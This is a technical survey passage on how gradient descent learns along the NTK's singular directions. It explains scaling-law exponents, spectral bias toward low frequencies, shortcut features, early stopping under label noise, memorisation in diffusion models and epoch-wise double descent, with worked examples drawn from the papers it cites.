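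For a ResNet, a common type of image network, that separates animate from inanimate objects in the CIFAR-5M dataset, the eigenvalues of the initial NTK are estimated to fall as i^(−2.0), and the label energy beyond the i-th direction as i^(−0.15). The loss of the linearised network should therefore fall as t^(−0.075) after t steps, so halving it would take about 10,000 times as many steps. Networks that changed their features during training had substantially different scaling exponents and lower losses.

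Adding layers can also change the exponent, even when the model remains linear in its input. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) prove in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* that, from small initial weights, more layers make the loss curve steeper if p < 1 but leave its exponent unchanged if p > 1. When p < 1, the weights keep growing, which increases the effective step size in a network with several layers.

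Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, offer a competing explanation for the power law in language models that doesn't involve the spectrum. They attribute it to the cross-entropy loss and to softmax, which turns a model's output scores into probabilities. To match a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, the scores must become very large. If β is their typical size, the excess loss is proportional to 1/β and its gradient to 1/β². Under gradient descent β then grows as t^(1/3), so the excess loss falls as t^(−1/3).

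One experiment used a single-layer model whose random inputs vary equally in every direction. With the squared loss, such a model would have no slow directions, but with softmax and peaked targets, its loss followed a power law with an exponent near 1/3. With flat targets, the loss fell almost exponentially. So a power law can arise without a decaying spectrum, although the experiment doesn't show which mechanism dominates in a large model.

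We can't tell the two explanations apart from the measured slope, because the spectral law also gives 1/3 when α = 1 and q = 1.5. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the losses of two families of language models, Pythia and Chinchilla, agree well with one-third scaling. But its fits fix the exponent in advance, so they show that 1/3 is compatible with the data more than they rule out other values. A stronger test of the spectral account would be to calculate p from a model's eigenvalues and label energies before training, then compare it with the learning curve.

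*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks the loss of language models down by token instead of by direction. The loss on an individual token falls in a fairly distinct step, and the times of these steps follow an approximate power law, so the total loss falls smoothly. A linear model's loss is similarly a sum over singular directions, but when the learning rate is small, the error along every direction shrinks fastest at the first update, whereas many tokens show little progress until late in training.

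## Why are smooth patterns and shortcuts learned first?

Gradient descent learns a pattern early if the model's features express it strongly. In many networks, the most strongly expressed patterns are smooth functions of the input. Spectral bias, the tendency to fit directions with large eigenvalues first, therefore often looks like a preference for smoothness. A misleading cue that many training examples share can also lie along a direction with a large eigenvalue, in which case gradient descent learns it early.

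### Low frequencies first

The frequency of a function describes how rapidly it oscillates as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, both when all the waves had the same amplitude and when the amplitude rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50.

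Rahaman and colleagues divided each fitted amplitude by its target to measure the fraction of each wave that the network had learned. Under the convergence formula, this fraction depends only on the eigenvalue, but the drop in loss also depends on the wave's amplitude. With unequal amplitudes, frequency 50 starts with 100 times as much energy as frequency 5, so it can account for more of the early drop in loss even while the network learns a smaller fraction of it.

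Frequencies are hard to measure on images because a Fourier transform over hundreds of pixels is impractical. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) therefore measures them only along the first principal component of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 inputs, and finds that networks learn low frequencies first there too. In *Frequency Principle* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported the same order for VGG16, a deep image-recognition network, and attributed it to the smoothness of common activation functions. They also pointed out that many standard equation solvers, such as the Jacobi method, remove high-frequency errors first, so iterative fitting does not always favour low frequencies.

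On MNIST, Rahaman and colleagues replaced the sine waves with the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel. They added noise to a two-class target, mostly on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. The network fitted the true target in about 200 iterations and the noise later. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias using eigenfunctions in general, with sine waves as one possible set.

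### Why the patterns on a circle are waves

Suppose that n inputs lie evenly spaced around a circle, and that the kernel h depends only on the angle between two inputs. Multiplying the kernel matrix by the labels cos(kθ) gives

Σ_j h(θ_i − θ_j) cos(kθ_j) = λ_k cos(kθ_i), where λ_k = Σ_m h(θ_m) cos(kθ_m)

Multiplying the kernel matrix by the wave gives the same wave at a different height, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix. Each entry of the product is a sum of the wave's values, with the largest weights on nearby inputs. A slow wave has almost the same value at those inputs, so the terms add up. With a fast wave, positive and negative terms largely cancel, which makes the eigenvalue small.

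Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for the two-layer ReLU network of Arora and colleagues, after adding a bias (a trainable constant) to each hidden unit. The kernel is then (1 + cos θ)(π − |θ|)/(4π). For large n, its eigenvalues are n times

- 1/8 + 1/(2π²) ≈ 0.176 for k = 0;
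- 1/16 + 1/(2π²) ≈ 0.113 for k = 1;
- (k² + 1)/(2π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards;
- 1/(2π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards.

(The paper lists Fourier coefficients, which are twice as large for k ≥ 1.) The eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k², so the learning time should grow as k². To test this, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves until the error fell to 5%. The time grew as k^1.94 for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a residual network with ten. They had derived the prediction only for the two-layer network, but it also held approximately for the deeper ones.

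### A slow wave and a fast one

For example, the target cos 4θ + cos 14θ has half its energy on each wave. The corresponding eigenvalues are 0.00383n and 0.000262n, a ratio of about 15. With a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, training from zero proceeds as follows.

| Steps | Error left at frequency 4 | Error left at frequency 14 | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 99% | 81% |
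| 100 | 11% | 86% | 38% |
| 500 | 0.002% | 47% | 11% |
| 2,000 | almost none | 5% | 0.1% |

The error at frequency 4 falls to 5% by step 136, but frequency 14 needs about 2,000 steps to get that far.

Basri and colleagues show a network learning a sum of waves with the same two frequencies. It fitted the slow wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000, a ratio of 440 instead of the predicted 15. A stricter standard for the second fit can hardly explain the difference. Even if 37% of the slow wave's error had remained after 50 passes, the formula would leave only about 10^(−13) of the fast wave's error after 22,000. The example supports the predicted order but not the predicted ratio, perhaps because that network's kernel was different or changed during training.

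### Higher dimensions

On a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which generalise sines and cosines. For inputs with d coordinates, the time needed to learn a harmonic of frequency k grows as k^d. Doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by 8 with three coordinates and by about 1,000 with ten. With three coordinates, where the predicted exponent is 3, the 2019 experiments gave exponents of 2.87 for a two-layer network with bias and 3.13 for a deep residual network.

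This growth assumes that the data cover the whole sphere. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface with a complicated shape. For example, if the data lie on a curve that winds back and forth through the input space, a function that varies slowly in that space can oscillate quickly along the curve.

### Where the data are dense

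The kernel matrix has one row per example, so a region with more examples contributes more terms to its eigenvalues. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out the effect on a circle divided into regions of constant density p. The eigenfunctions then satisfy

f″(x) = −p(x) f(x)/(πλ)

Within each region, each eigenfunction is a wave of frequency k = √(p/(πλ)), where p is the region's density and λ is the eigenvalue. A single eigenfunction therefore oscillates twice as fast in a region with four times the density. Solving for the eigenvalue gives λ = p/(πk²), so the time needed to learn frequency k is proportional to k²/p.

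In an experiment with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, a two-layer network learned at speeds in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. The match was weaker on a sphere with two halves of different density, where density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. Basri and colleagues attribute this shortfall to sampling.

The order of learning thus depends partly on how dense the data is in each region. A network can fit frequency 10 in a dense region in the time it takes to fit frequency 5 in a region a quarter as dense. When a smooth signal carries high-frequency noise, the network may fit the noise in dense regions before it has learned the signal in sparse ones.

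*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that the theory of spectral bias had covered only uniform and piecewise constant data densities, although most real datasets are highly clustered. Spectral bias does occur on such data, and *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured it in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

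### When low frequencies come later

Removing the bias from the two-layer network breaks the usual order. The kernel is then the original one from Arora and colleagues. Its eigenvalue is zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so the network can learn cos 14θ but not cos 3θ. When Basri and colleagues tried to train this network on odd frequencies in 2019, the error had barely changed after 1,800 iterations.

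They also trained only the outgoing weights of a bias-free network on 51 points from cos 3θ. The network fitted the points perfectly using only even frequencies, but it oscillated wildly between them. If the points are evenly spaced, such a fit is possible because cos 48θ equals cos 3θ at every point.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) traces the order of learning to the data. It studies fully connected networks with activation functions such as tanh and sine, as first their width and then their depth go to infinity. At one critical setting of the initial weights, the NTK becomes proportional to the matrix of correlations between the network's responses to different inputs. For inputs of moderate size, the entries of this matrix are close to the cosine similarities between the inputs.

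The eigenvectors of the NTK are then close to the left singular vectors of the data matrix after each row is scaled to length one, so the network learns in nearly the same order as linear regression on the normalised inputs. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) had already linked the order of learning to the principal components of the data, in both linear models and deep networks.

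Combette and colleagues illustrate the idea with a layer that turns a single number x into many features of the form sin(wx + b). The frequencies w come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_f, and the phases b are random. The eigenvalue for frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/(2σ_f²)) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/(2σ_f²))

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue is largest at frequency zero, so the network learns low frequencies first. If μ is well above σ_f, the peak is near μ instead. The paper describes this change for any nonzero μ, but if μ is no larger than σ_f, the two terms merge into a single peak at zero. For μ = 10 and σ_f = 2, the eigenvalue at frequency 14 is about 12 times the one at frequency 4, so the network would fit cos 14x before cos 4x, the reverse of the order on the circle.

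This example is a calculation. The supporting experiments compare the spectra of the NTK and the correlation matrix at initialisation, which agree almost perfectly for networks with orthogonal initial weights. The theory doesn't cover ReLU networks or kernels that change during training.

### Shortcuts along strong directions

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the labels in the training set but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies several datasets with planted shortcuts. In Patched-MNIST, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A small patch marks the corner of 95% of the training images in the first class and 5% of those in the second. In the test set, it appears on half the images of each class.

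As a vector of +1s and −1s, the patch agrees with 95% of the training labels, so its correlation with them is 0.9 and 81% of the label energy lies along it. If this vector is also a top singular direction, gradient descent removes 81% of the training loss in the fast phase without using the shape of the digits. On a test set where the patch is uncorrelated with the labels, the resulting predictions have a mean squared error of 1.81, compared with 1 for predicting zero every time.

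A shortcut therefore needs both a large eigenvalue and label energy. The widest axis of Chou and colleagues' elongated clouds had only the first.

Lim and colleagues explain the large eigenvalue using a linear network and clustered data. If the cluster means are perpendicular and have length one, a cluster that holds a share π_k of the examples has a direction with eigenvalue π_k + s², where s² is the average variance within clusters. After training on the squared loss, the weight on that direction is π_k/(π_k + s²), up to sign. Suppose two clusters with the shortcut each hold 47.5% of the examples, and two without it each hold 2.5%.

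| Variance s² | Ratio of learning speeds | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 13.9 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

With no variance, the model learns the shortcut much sooner, but the shortcut has no lasting advantage. More variance narrows the gap in speed but leaves the final model more dependent on the shortcut, because the variance acts like the penalty in ridge regression. Longer training cannot remove this imbalance.

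To test the idea on nonlinear networks, Lim and colleagues calculated the uncentred kernel-target alignment, which they call availability, for both the shortcut and the true labels. They used the network's NTK on 500 training images. After 1,000 updates on the squared loss, the shortcut's score was higher by

- 0.083 ± 0.004 on Colored-MNIST, where colour replaces the patch;
- 0.012 ± 0.005 on Patched-MNIST;
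- 0.018 ± 0.008 on Waterbirds, where 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land;
- 0.026 ± 0.009 on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and most blond people are women.

The background influenced a pretrained ResNet-18's predictions on Waterbirds. The model recognised 93% of waterbirds over water but 47% of those over land. It mistook 24% of landbirds over water for waterbirds, compared with 0.6% of those over land.

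The alignment scores are weaker evidence for the photographs than for the digits. Lim and colleagues chose the photographic shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, which makes the comparison partly circular. Under the Waterbirds shortcut label, only waterbirds over water count as waterbirds, so it differs from the true label on 1.3% of the images. About 78% of the images show landbirds, so 31% of the true label's energy lies along the constant direction, where every example has the same value. For the shortcut label, the share is 34%. This difference alone could produce the gap of 0.018, and centring the kernel would remove it. The digit datasets largely avoid this problem because their classes are nearly equal in size.

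The best evidence for the mechanism is that the shortcut's score rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. On both digit datasets, the test predictions matched the shortcut better than the true labels only early in training, as expected if the digits' shapes lie on weaker directions. The network still reached only about 92% on Colored-MNIST, compared with over 98% on ordinary MNIST.

A strong cue can also mask another one. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a ResNet-18 without pretraining at first predicted "landbird" for every image. The background had a lower score than the true labels throughout, yet the final predictions matched the background better than the true labels.

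### Fast does not mean simple or useful

A pattern that the features express strongly need not be simple to describe. For inputs made of bits, *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) defines frequency using parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among certain bits is even or odd. The parity of all the bits is a one-line rule, but it has the highest possible frequency because flipping any bit changes the answer. Xu and colleagues link networks' poor generalisation on parity functions to their bias towards low frequencies.

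Learning smooth patterns first helps when the true function is smooth. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used small networks to calculate correlation functions in physics. They trained each network on a symmetry equation and one known value, and built in how the function behaves near one end of its range. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, yet the networks came within a few percent of the correct ones. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the unusual smoothness of the physical solutions. Polynomial fits that suppress the rapidly oscillating terms also worked well in a few cases, which supports that explanation.

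For image classifiers, smoothness can matter more in some parts of the input space than in others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that training changes that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to give the learned function higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

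## When does stopping before the slow phase lower test error?

Stopping early lowers test error when the directions still to be fitted carry more noise than signal. Label errors spread about equally over all singular directions, while true labels often have most of their energy on the strong ones. When they do, the fast phase fits mostly signal and the slow phase mostly noise. But weak directions can also carry real signal, which the model doesn't learn if training stops early.

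### Signal and noise along one direction

As in the analysis of linear networks, let c_i be the signal along u_i, s² the variance of the noise along u_i, and f_i the fraction that gradient descent has fitted. The average squared error in the weight along v_i is [(1 − f_i)²c_i² + f_i²s²]/σ_i², where the first term comes from the missing signal and the second from the fitted noise. In inverse problems, where the aim is to recover the weights, dividing by σ_i² means that fitting noise along directions with small σ_i adds a large error.

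For test error, what matters is how much a wrong weight changes the predictions on new examples. If h_i is the mean squared component of a new example along v_i, direction i adds h_i times the squared weight error. On the training examples this mean is σ_i²/n. If new examples vary by the same amount, σ_i² cancels and the contribution is

[(1 − f_i)²c_i² + f_i²s²]/n

Fitting noise on a weak direction then adds no more test error than fitting it on a strong one, because the large error in the weight multiplies a small component of the input.

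The best fraction to fit is still c_i²/(c_i² + s²). *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) also finds this. The table shows how much stopping at that fraction reduces the error, with times in units of the direction's time constant and errors in units of s²/n.

| Signal energy / noise energy | Best fraction to fit | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error with no fitting | Error with complete fitting |
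|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.4 | 0.91 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |

Fitting a singular direction completely gives a lower test error than not fitting it only if its signal energy exceeds its noise energy. Compared with complete fitting, stopping at the best time avoids most of the error when the signal is much weaker than the noise, but almost none when it is much stronger. The best stopping time grows only logarithmically with the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. Advani and Saxe found the same logarithmic growth for whole models, and that stopping at the best time gives a test error close to that of the best ridge penalty.

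### Does some early stopping always help?

Near the end of training, every f_i is close to 1. Stopping there, rather than continuing to f_i = 1, reduces the noise term by about 2(1 − f_i)s² and adds only (1 − f_i)²c_i² of missing signal. If there is noise on every direction, some finite stopping time therefore gives lower test error than complete convergence. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves this kind of result for data with any spectrum and for many schedules of changing step sizes. It also identifies exceptions, including models that already have a strong enough ridge penalty.

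The benefit of stopping early may be tiny, however. It is largest when the labels are mostly noise along many weak directions, and when new examples vary more along those directions than the training examples do. This difference in variance is common when the number of examples is close to the number of features. With 100 independent features of variance 1 and 200 examples, the training variance σ_i²/n ranges from about 0.09 along the weakest direction to 2.9 along the strongest, although the true variance is 1 along all of them. Fitting noise along the weakest direction then adds about 12 times as much test error as it would if the training variance were also 1. With 100 examples, the smallest singular value is close to zero and the added error can be enormous.

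*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) studies a linear model whose eigenvalues follow a power law. The labels are exact, but the weight updates contain random noise. The test error still falls and then rises, and more noise makes it worse. The exact trade-off is harder to calculate for classifiers trained on the logistic loss, because its curvature changes during training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that early stopping helps these classifiers, but leaves the exact trade-off open.

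### Information and nuisance spaces

*Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) develops this picture into a theory of neural networks. Its representation matrix is the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients used to compute the NTK. For a chosen cutoff α, the information space is the span of the left singular vectors whose singular values are at least α, and the remaining directions form the nuisance space. The label energy in the information space is the height of the alignment curve at τ = α.

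The first example of the split is a linear model with 200 examples and 500 features. The clean feature matrix has rank 5, its five nonzero singular values all equal 1, and the clean labels depend only on these five directions. Every feature then receives independent noise with standard deviation 0.2/√200, and every label receives independent noise with standard deviation 2/√200. New examples have fresh noise of the same size.

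The test error fell quickly over the first few iterations and then rose slowly. Oymak and colleagues split this error into its parts in the information space and the nuisance space, and found that the first fell quickly while the second rose slowly.

The two speeds come from the singular values. After the noise is added, random-matrix formulas give about 1.07 for the five informative singular values and between about 0.12 and 0.52 for the other 195. The 195 nuisance directions therefore take 4 to 85 times longer to fit. They also contain 97.5% of the label noise. Fitting all of this noise adds about 65 to the squared length of the weight vector. Because these weights multiply the fresh noise in each new example's features, the test loss rises by about 1.3, on top of an unavoidable 2 from the noise in the test labels.

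For a network with one hidden layer, Oymak and colleagues prove that after a number of steps proportional to Γ/(ηα²), the classification error on new data is at most

2‖y_N‖/√n + (C/√n)(√(Σ_{σ_i ≥ α} (u_i·y)²/σ_i²) + Γ‖y_N‖/α) + smaller terms

Here y_N is the part of the label vector in the nuisance space, Γ ≥ 1 sets the length of training, and C depends on the activation function and the number of classes. The term 2‖y_N‖/√n accounts for labels the network has not fitted, and the term with C bounds how far the weights have moved. Lowering the cutoff shrinks y_N but adds smaller singular values to the sum. For a fixed relative cutoff, the necessary width grows only as log n, compared with n⁷ in the theorem of Arora and colleagues, because the network does not have to fit the weakest directions.

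### Networks trained on wrong labels

Oymak and colleagues tested the theory by training ResNet20, an image network with 270,000 weights, on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images of cars, planes and birds. They used the squared loss and defined the information space as the top 50 of about 30,000 singular directions.

With correct labels, the residual shrank in both spaces, and the training and test errors fell together over 400 epochs (passes through the data), so the slow phase did no visible harm. With half of the labels changed to a wrong class, the test error was lowest at about epoch 100, then rose steadily until epoch 800 while the training error kept falling. During this rise, the error on test images stayed stable in the information space and grew in the nuisance space. The comparison supports the idea that the slow phase is harmful because of the noise it fits.

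At the start of training, 52% of the correct labels' energy and 34% of the corrupted labels' energy lay in the information space. Part of each figure is an artefact of how the labels are coded. Each label is a list of three numbers, with a 1 for its class and 0s elsewhere, so a third of the energy lies along patterns that are the same for every image. If these patterns are all in the information space, then about 19% of the correct labels' total energy is in that space and distinguishes the classes. Corrupting half of the labels divides that part by 16, so the predicted total for the corrupted labels is about 35%, close to the measured 34%.

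The experiment supports the mechanism more than the bound, which would give no useful guarantee here even if the theorem covered ResNet20. With correct labels, the nuisance part of the label vector is 0.69 times as long as the whole vector at initialisation. The first term of the bound alone is therefore 1.38, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. After training, the ratio was 0.16 because the network's features had changed to fit the labels.

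### A bound that penalises weak directions

The theorem of Arora and colleagues for wide two-layer networks also comes with a bound on test error. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the expected loss on new data after complete training is at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), where yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ (u_i·y)²/λ_i

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. (The paper writes H for the kernel matrix K.)

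The sum is the squared length of the shortest weight change that fits all the labels, and the proof shows that gradient descent moves the weights by almost exactly that length. Arora and colleagues then bound the Rademacher complexity of networks within a distance B of the initial weights, which measures how well these networks can match random signs on n examples. It is at most about B/√(2n). A standard theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss by twice this complexity. Since the training loss is close to zero, this gives the formula.

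Dividing by λ_i makes the bound very sensitive to weak directions. With 10,000 examples, ±1 labels, and nearly all the label energy at an eigenvalue of 1,000, the bound is about 0.045. Moving one unit of energy, 0.01% of the total, to an eigenvalue of 0.001 raises the bound to 0.45.

The bound is useless for random labels, as it should be. Random labels have one unit of energy on average in each direction, and the eigenvalues average 1/2, so yᵀK⁻¹y averages at least 2n and the quantity under the root averages at least 4. For labels that are a linear function β·x of the inputs, Arora and colleagues prove that yᵀK⁻¹y is at most 9‖β‖² for any number of examples, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n. When they replaced more and more of the labels with random ones, on two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR, the bound followed the trend of the test error.

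The bound covers training to convergence, so we can't use it to decide when to stop. It can also greatly overestimate the error from weak directions. When new examples vary as the training examples do, fitting noise adds s²/n to the test error for each weak direction, whatever its eigenvalue, but the bound grows with the full length of the weights.

### What the constant hides in a simpler bound

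Marreddy and Liu simplify this bound using their finding that label energy scales as λ_i². If (u_i·y)² = cλ_i² for every direction, then yᵀK⁻¹y = c tr(K), where tr(K) is the sum of the eigenvalues. Their resulting bound on test loss is O(tr(K)/n).

This form drops the square root and hides the dependence on n. The average eigenvalue, tr(K)/n, is 1/2 for any dataset and any labels. Substituting it into the original bound gives √c, so whether the bound improves with more data depends only on c.

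The label energies must add up to ‖y‖², which is n for ±1 labels, so

c = n/Σλ_i²

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of K's n² entries. The average of those squares approaches a constant m₂ as the sample grows, so c is about 1/(n m₂) and the bound falls as 1/√(n m₂). For example, if every pair of images were 60 degrees apart, the off-diagonal entries would be 1/6, and the bound would be about 0.58 with 100 examples and 0.06 with 10,000.

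The bound therefore improves with more data only if the law holds with the same exponent at every sample size. If the energy were instead proportional to λ_i (an exponent of 1), c would be 2, yᵀK⁻¹y would be 2n, and the bound would be 2 for every n, no better than for random labels. This is a serious weakness of the argument, because the exponent appears to be close to 1 in Velikanov and Yarotsky's larger MNIST sample.

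### Spectrum and alignment in kernel regression

Canatar and colleagues replace such bounds with a formula for the typical test error. Their model is kernel regression with an optional ridge penalty, trained to convergence. Let μ_i be the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole input distribution, p_i the target's power on eigenfunction i, and s² the variance of the label noise. With some rearrangement, the formula is

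test error = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ [(1 − f_i)²p_i + f_i²s²/n]

with f_i = nμ_i/(nμ_i + κ) and γ = (1/n) Σ f_i²

The sum expresses the same trade-off between missing signal and fitted noise. The number κ acts as a ridge penalty. It solves κ = ridge + (κ/n) Σ f_i, so it stays positive even when the actual ridge penalty is zero, provided the kernel has more eigenfunctions than there are examples. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for how imperfectly a finite sample represents the directions.

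The formula depends on alignment through p_i. When μ_i is large, f_i is close to 1, so power on that eigenfunction adds little error. Canatar and colleagues compared two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel eigenvalues were nearly the same for both, but the labels for 0s and 1s had more of their power on the top eigenfunctions, and the test error on that task fell faster as the number of examples grew. The formula closely matched both learning curves.

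The noise term adds up to s²γ/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on the target. When there is no ridge penalty and the eigenvalues fall as i^(−q), γ is 1 − 1/q for large n, so fitting all the noise adds (q − 1)s² to the test error. For q = 1.35, the exponent measured on MNIST, this is 35% of the noise variance, compared with 100% for q = 2. A slowly decaying spectrum spreads the noise over many weak directions that matter little for new examples, so stopping early helps less.

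Any part of the target that the kernel cannot express also acts as noise, so early stopping can help even when every label is correct.

The formula is for a ridge penalty, not a stopping time. But Sonthalia and colleagues cite a theorem by Ali and co-authors showing that, under gradient flow, stopping at time t gives at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression with penalty 1/t.

### Learning before memorising in diffusion models

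A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. During training, it receives images with added noise and learns to estimate that noise. A model that exactly minimized the training loss would reproduce the training images, but in practice diffusion models train for a long time, producing new images, before they start to copy.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace this delay to a gap in the spectrum of the NTK. They consider n images with d pixels, each repeated with m different samples of noise. The kernel matrix then has one row for each of the nm noisy images. In the fixed-feature regime with n much larger than d, its eigenvalues include two groups:

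- large ones, of order nm/d, whose directions express features shared by the whole distribution of images;
- small ones, of order m, whose directions contrast noisy copies of the same image.

The small group disappears when m = 1 because there are no repeated copies to contrast. This is the main difference from ordinary regression with noisy labels.

The loss is an average over all nm examples, so learning a direction with eigenvalue λ takes time of order nm/(dλ). The time to learn the shared features therefore doesn't depend on n, while memorisation takes time of order n/d, so doubling the number of images doubles the time before memorisation without delaying useful learning. Urfin and colleagues also calculate the bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over training sets. With the best ridge penalty, which stands in for the best stopping time, the squared bias shrinks as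 (d/n)². With no penalty, it does not shrink as n grows.

An experiment on 32 × 32 greyscale faces from CelebA tested the theory with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Instead of stopping training early, it kept only the top r directions of the kernel matrix. Image quality began to improve at about the same r for every number of training images n, while the model began to copy training images at an r proportional to n. For larger n, the test loss was lowest at r ≈ n. For small n, the two stages overlapped, and the model started to copy before its images looked plausible.

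The upper group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the predicted d, probably because real images vary far more along some directions than others. The theory also assumes a fixed noise level and the same m noise samples throughout training, whereas real training draws fresh noise at every step.

A gap at rank n also appeared in a U-Net, a standard diffusion architecture, trained on 256 faces. It persisted while the network's features changed and the share of copied images rose from 0 to 86%. Urfin and colleagues added a penalty on the weights equal to the n-th eigenvalue, which mainly damps the directions below the gap. With the penalty, the network copied no images over 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its images were copies without it. The test loss was no worse. This intervention is stronger evidence than the matching spectra, although it comes from a very small training set.

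### Rare signal on weak directions

Memorisation in diffusion models is a favourable case for early stopping because the directions below the gap help little with new images. But a real pattern that occurs in only a few examples can also have a small singular value.

Suppose a feature equals 1 on ten of 10,000 examples and 0 on the rest. On its own, this feature has σ² = 10, while a similar feature present in half of the examples has σ² = 5,000, so gradient descent fits the rare feature 500 times more slowly. If all ten examples have the label +1, the rare feature's direction has a label energy of 10, which is 0.1% of the total.

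Redrawing 20% of the labels at random leaves 64% of this energy as signal, or 6.4, and adds a noise energy of 0.36. The best fraction to fit is then 95%, so the pattern is well worth learning. But suppose that 99 other directions have the same singular value and contain only noise. Gradient descent fits all 100 at the same speed, and the fraction that minimises their total error is

6.4/(6.4 + 100 × 0.36) ≈ 15%

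At the stopping time with the lowest average error, the model's prediction for the rare group is therefore about 0.12, when it should be 0.8 given the share of redrawn labels. A common feature that points the wrong way could easily outweigh such a small prediction. This failure barely raises the average test error because the group is small, but it would be visible in the error measured on the rare group alone.

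Ordinary classes can also have signal on weak directions. In Ma and Belkin's MNIST experiment, for example, a model stopped at the end of its fast phase would have been noticeably worse.

### Why test error can fall twice

When the labels have signal on both strong and weak directions, the test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run, which is called epoch-wise double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz explain it as the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their minima at different times.

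Their linear example has two features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.15 and true weights of 1.5 and 10, so both have a signal energy of 2.25. The step size is 0.05. The table adds a noise energy of 2 in each direction, in the same units, and leaves out the constant error from noise in the test labels.

| Steps | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
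| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 76 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| End of training | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total error rises the first time because the model fits noise on the strong direction before it has learned much on the weak one. It then falls below its earlier minimum as the model learns the weak direction's signal, and rises again as the model fits the noise there. In this example, the temporary rise occurs only if the noise energy is at least about a third of the signal energy. The model must also learn the two directions at well-separated speeds, since otherwise their error curves would merge into one.

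Nakkiran and co-authors had suggested instead that longer training increases a model's effective complexity until it can fit the whole training set. Heckel and Yilmaz's example applies when there are far more training examples than features, which counts against this as a general explanation. In a five-layer image network trained with 20% random labels, they attribute the two curves to layers that learn at different speeds, so the singular directions of a fixed representation may not be the whole cause in real networks. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) begins to connect these explanations by deriving a necessary condition for double descent in a two-layer linear network.

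Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, propose that the second fall in test error comes from features that are informative but slow to learn. In their linear model, only directions with above-average eigenvalues have label noise. The weaker directions have none, so fitting them always helps, and the test error falls at the end of training. This assumption about the noise is artificial, because ordinary label errors spread over all directions. Heckel and Yilmaz's example shows that a second fall can occur without it.

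The model makes testable predictions about how noise affects the test error during training. With little noise, the error falls throughout. With moderate noise, it falls, rises, and then falls again to its lowest value. With a lot of noise, the first minimum is lower than the second. Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels. In the wider networks, the test error fell a second time once the noise exceeded about 2.5%, but at higher noise levels this second fall no longer reached the first minimum.

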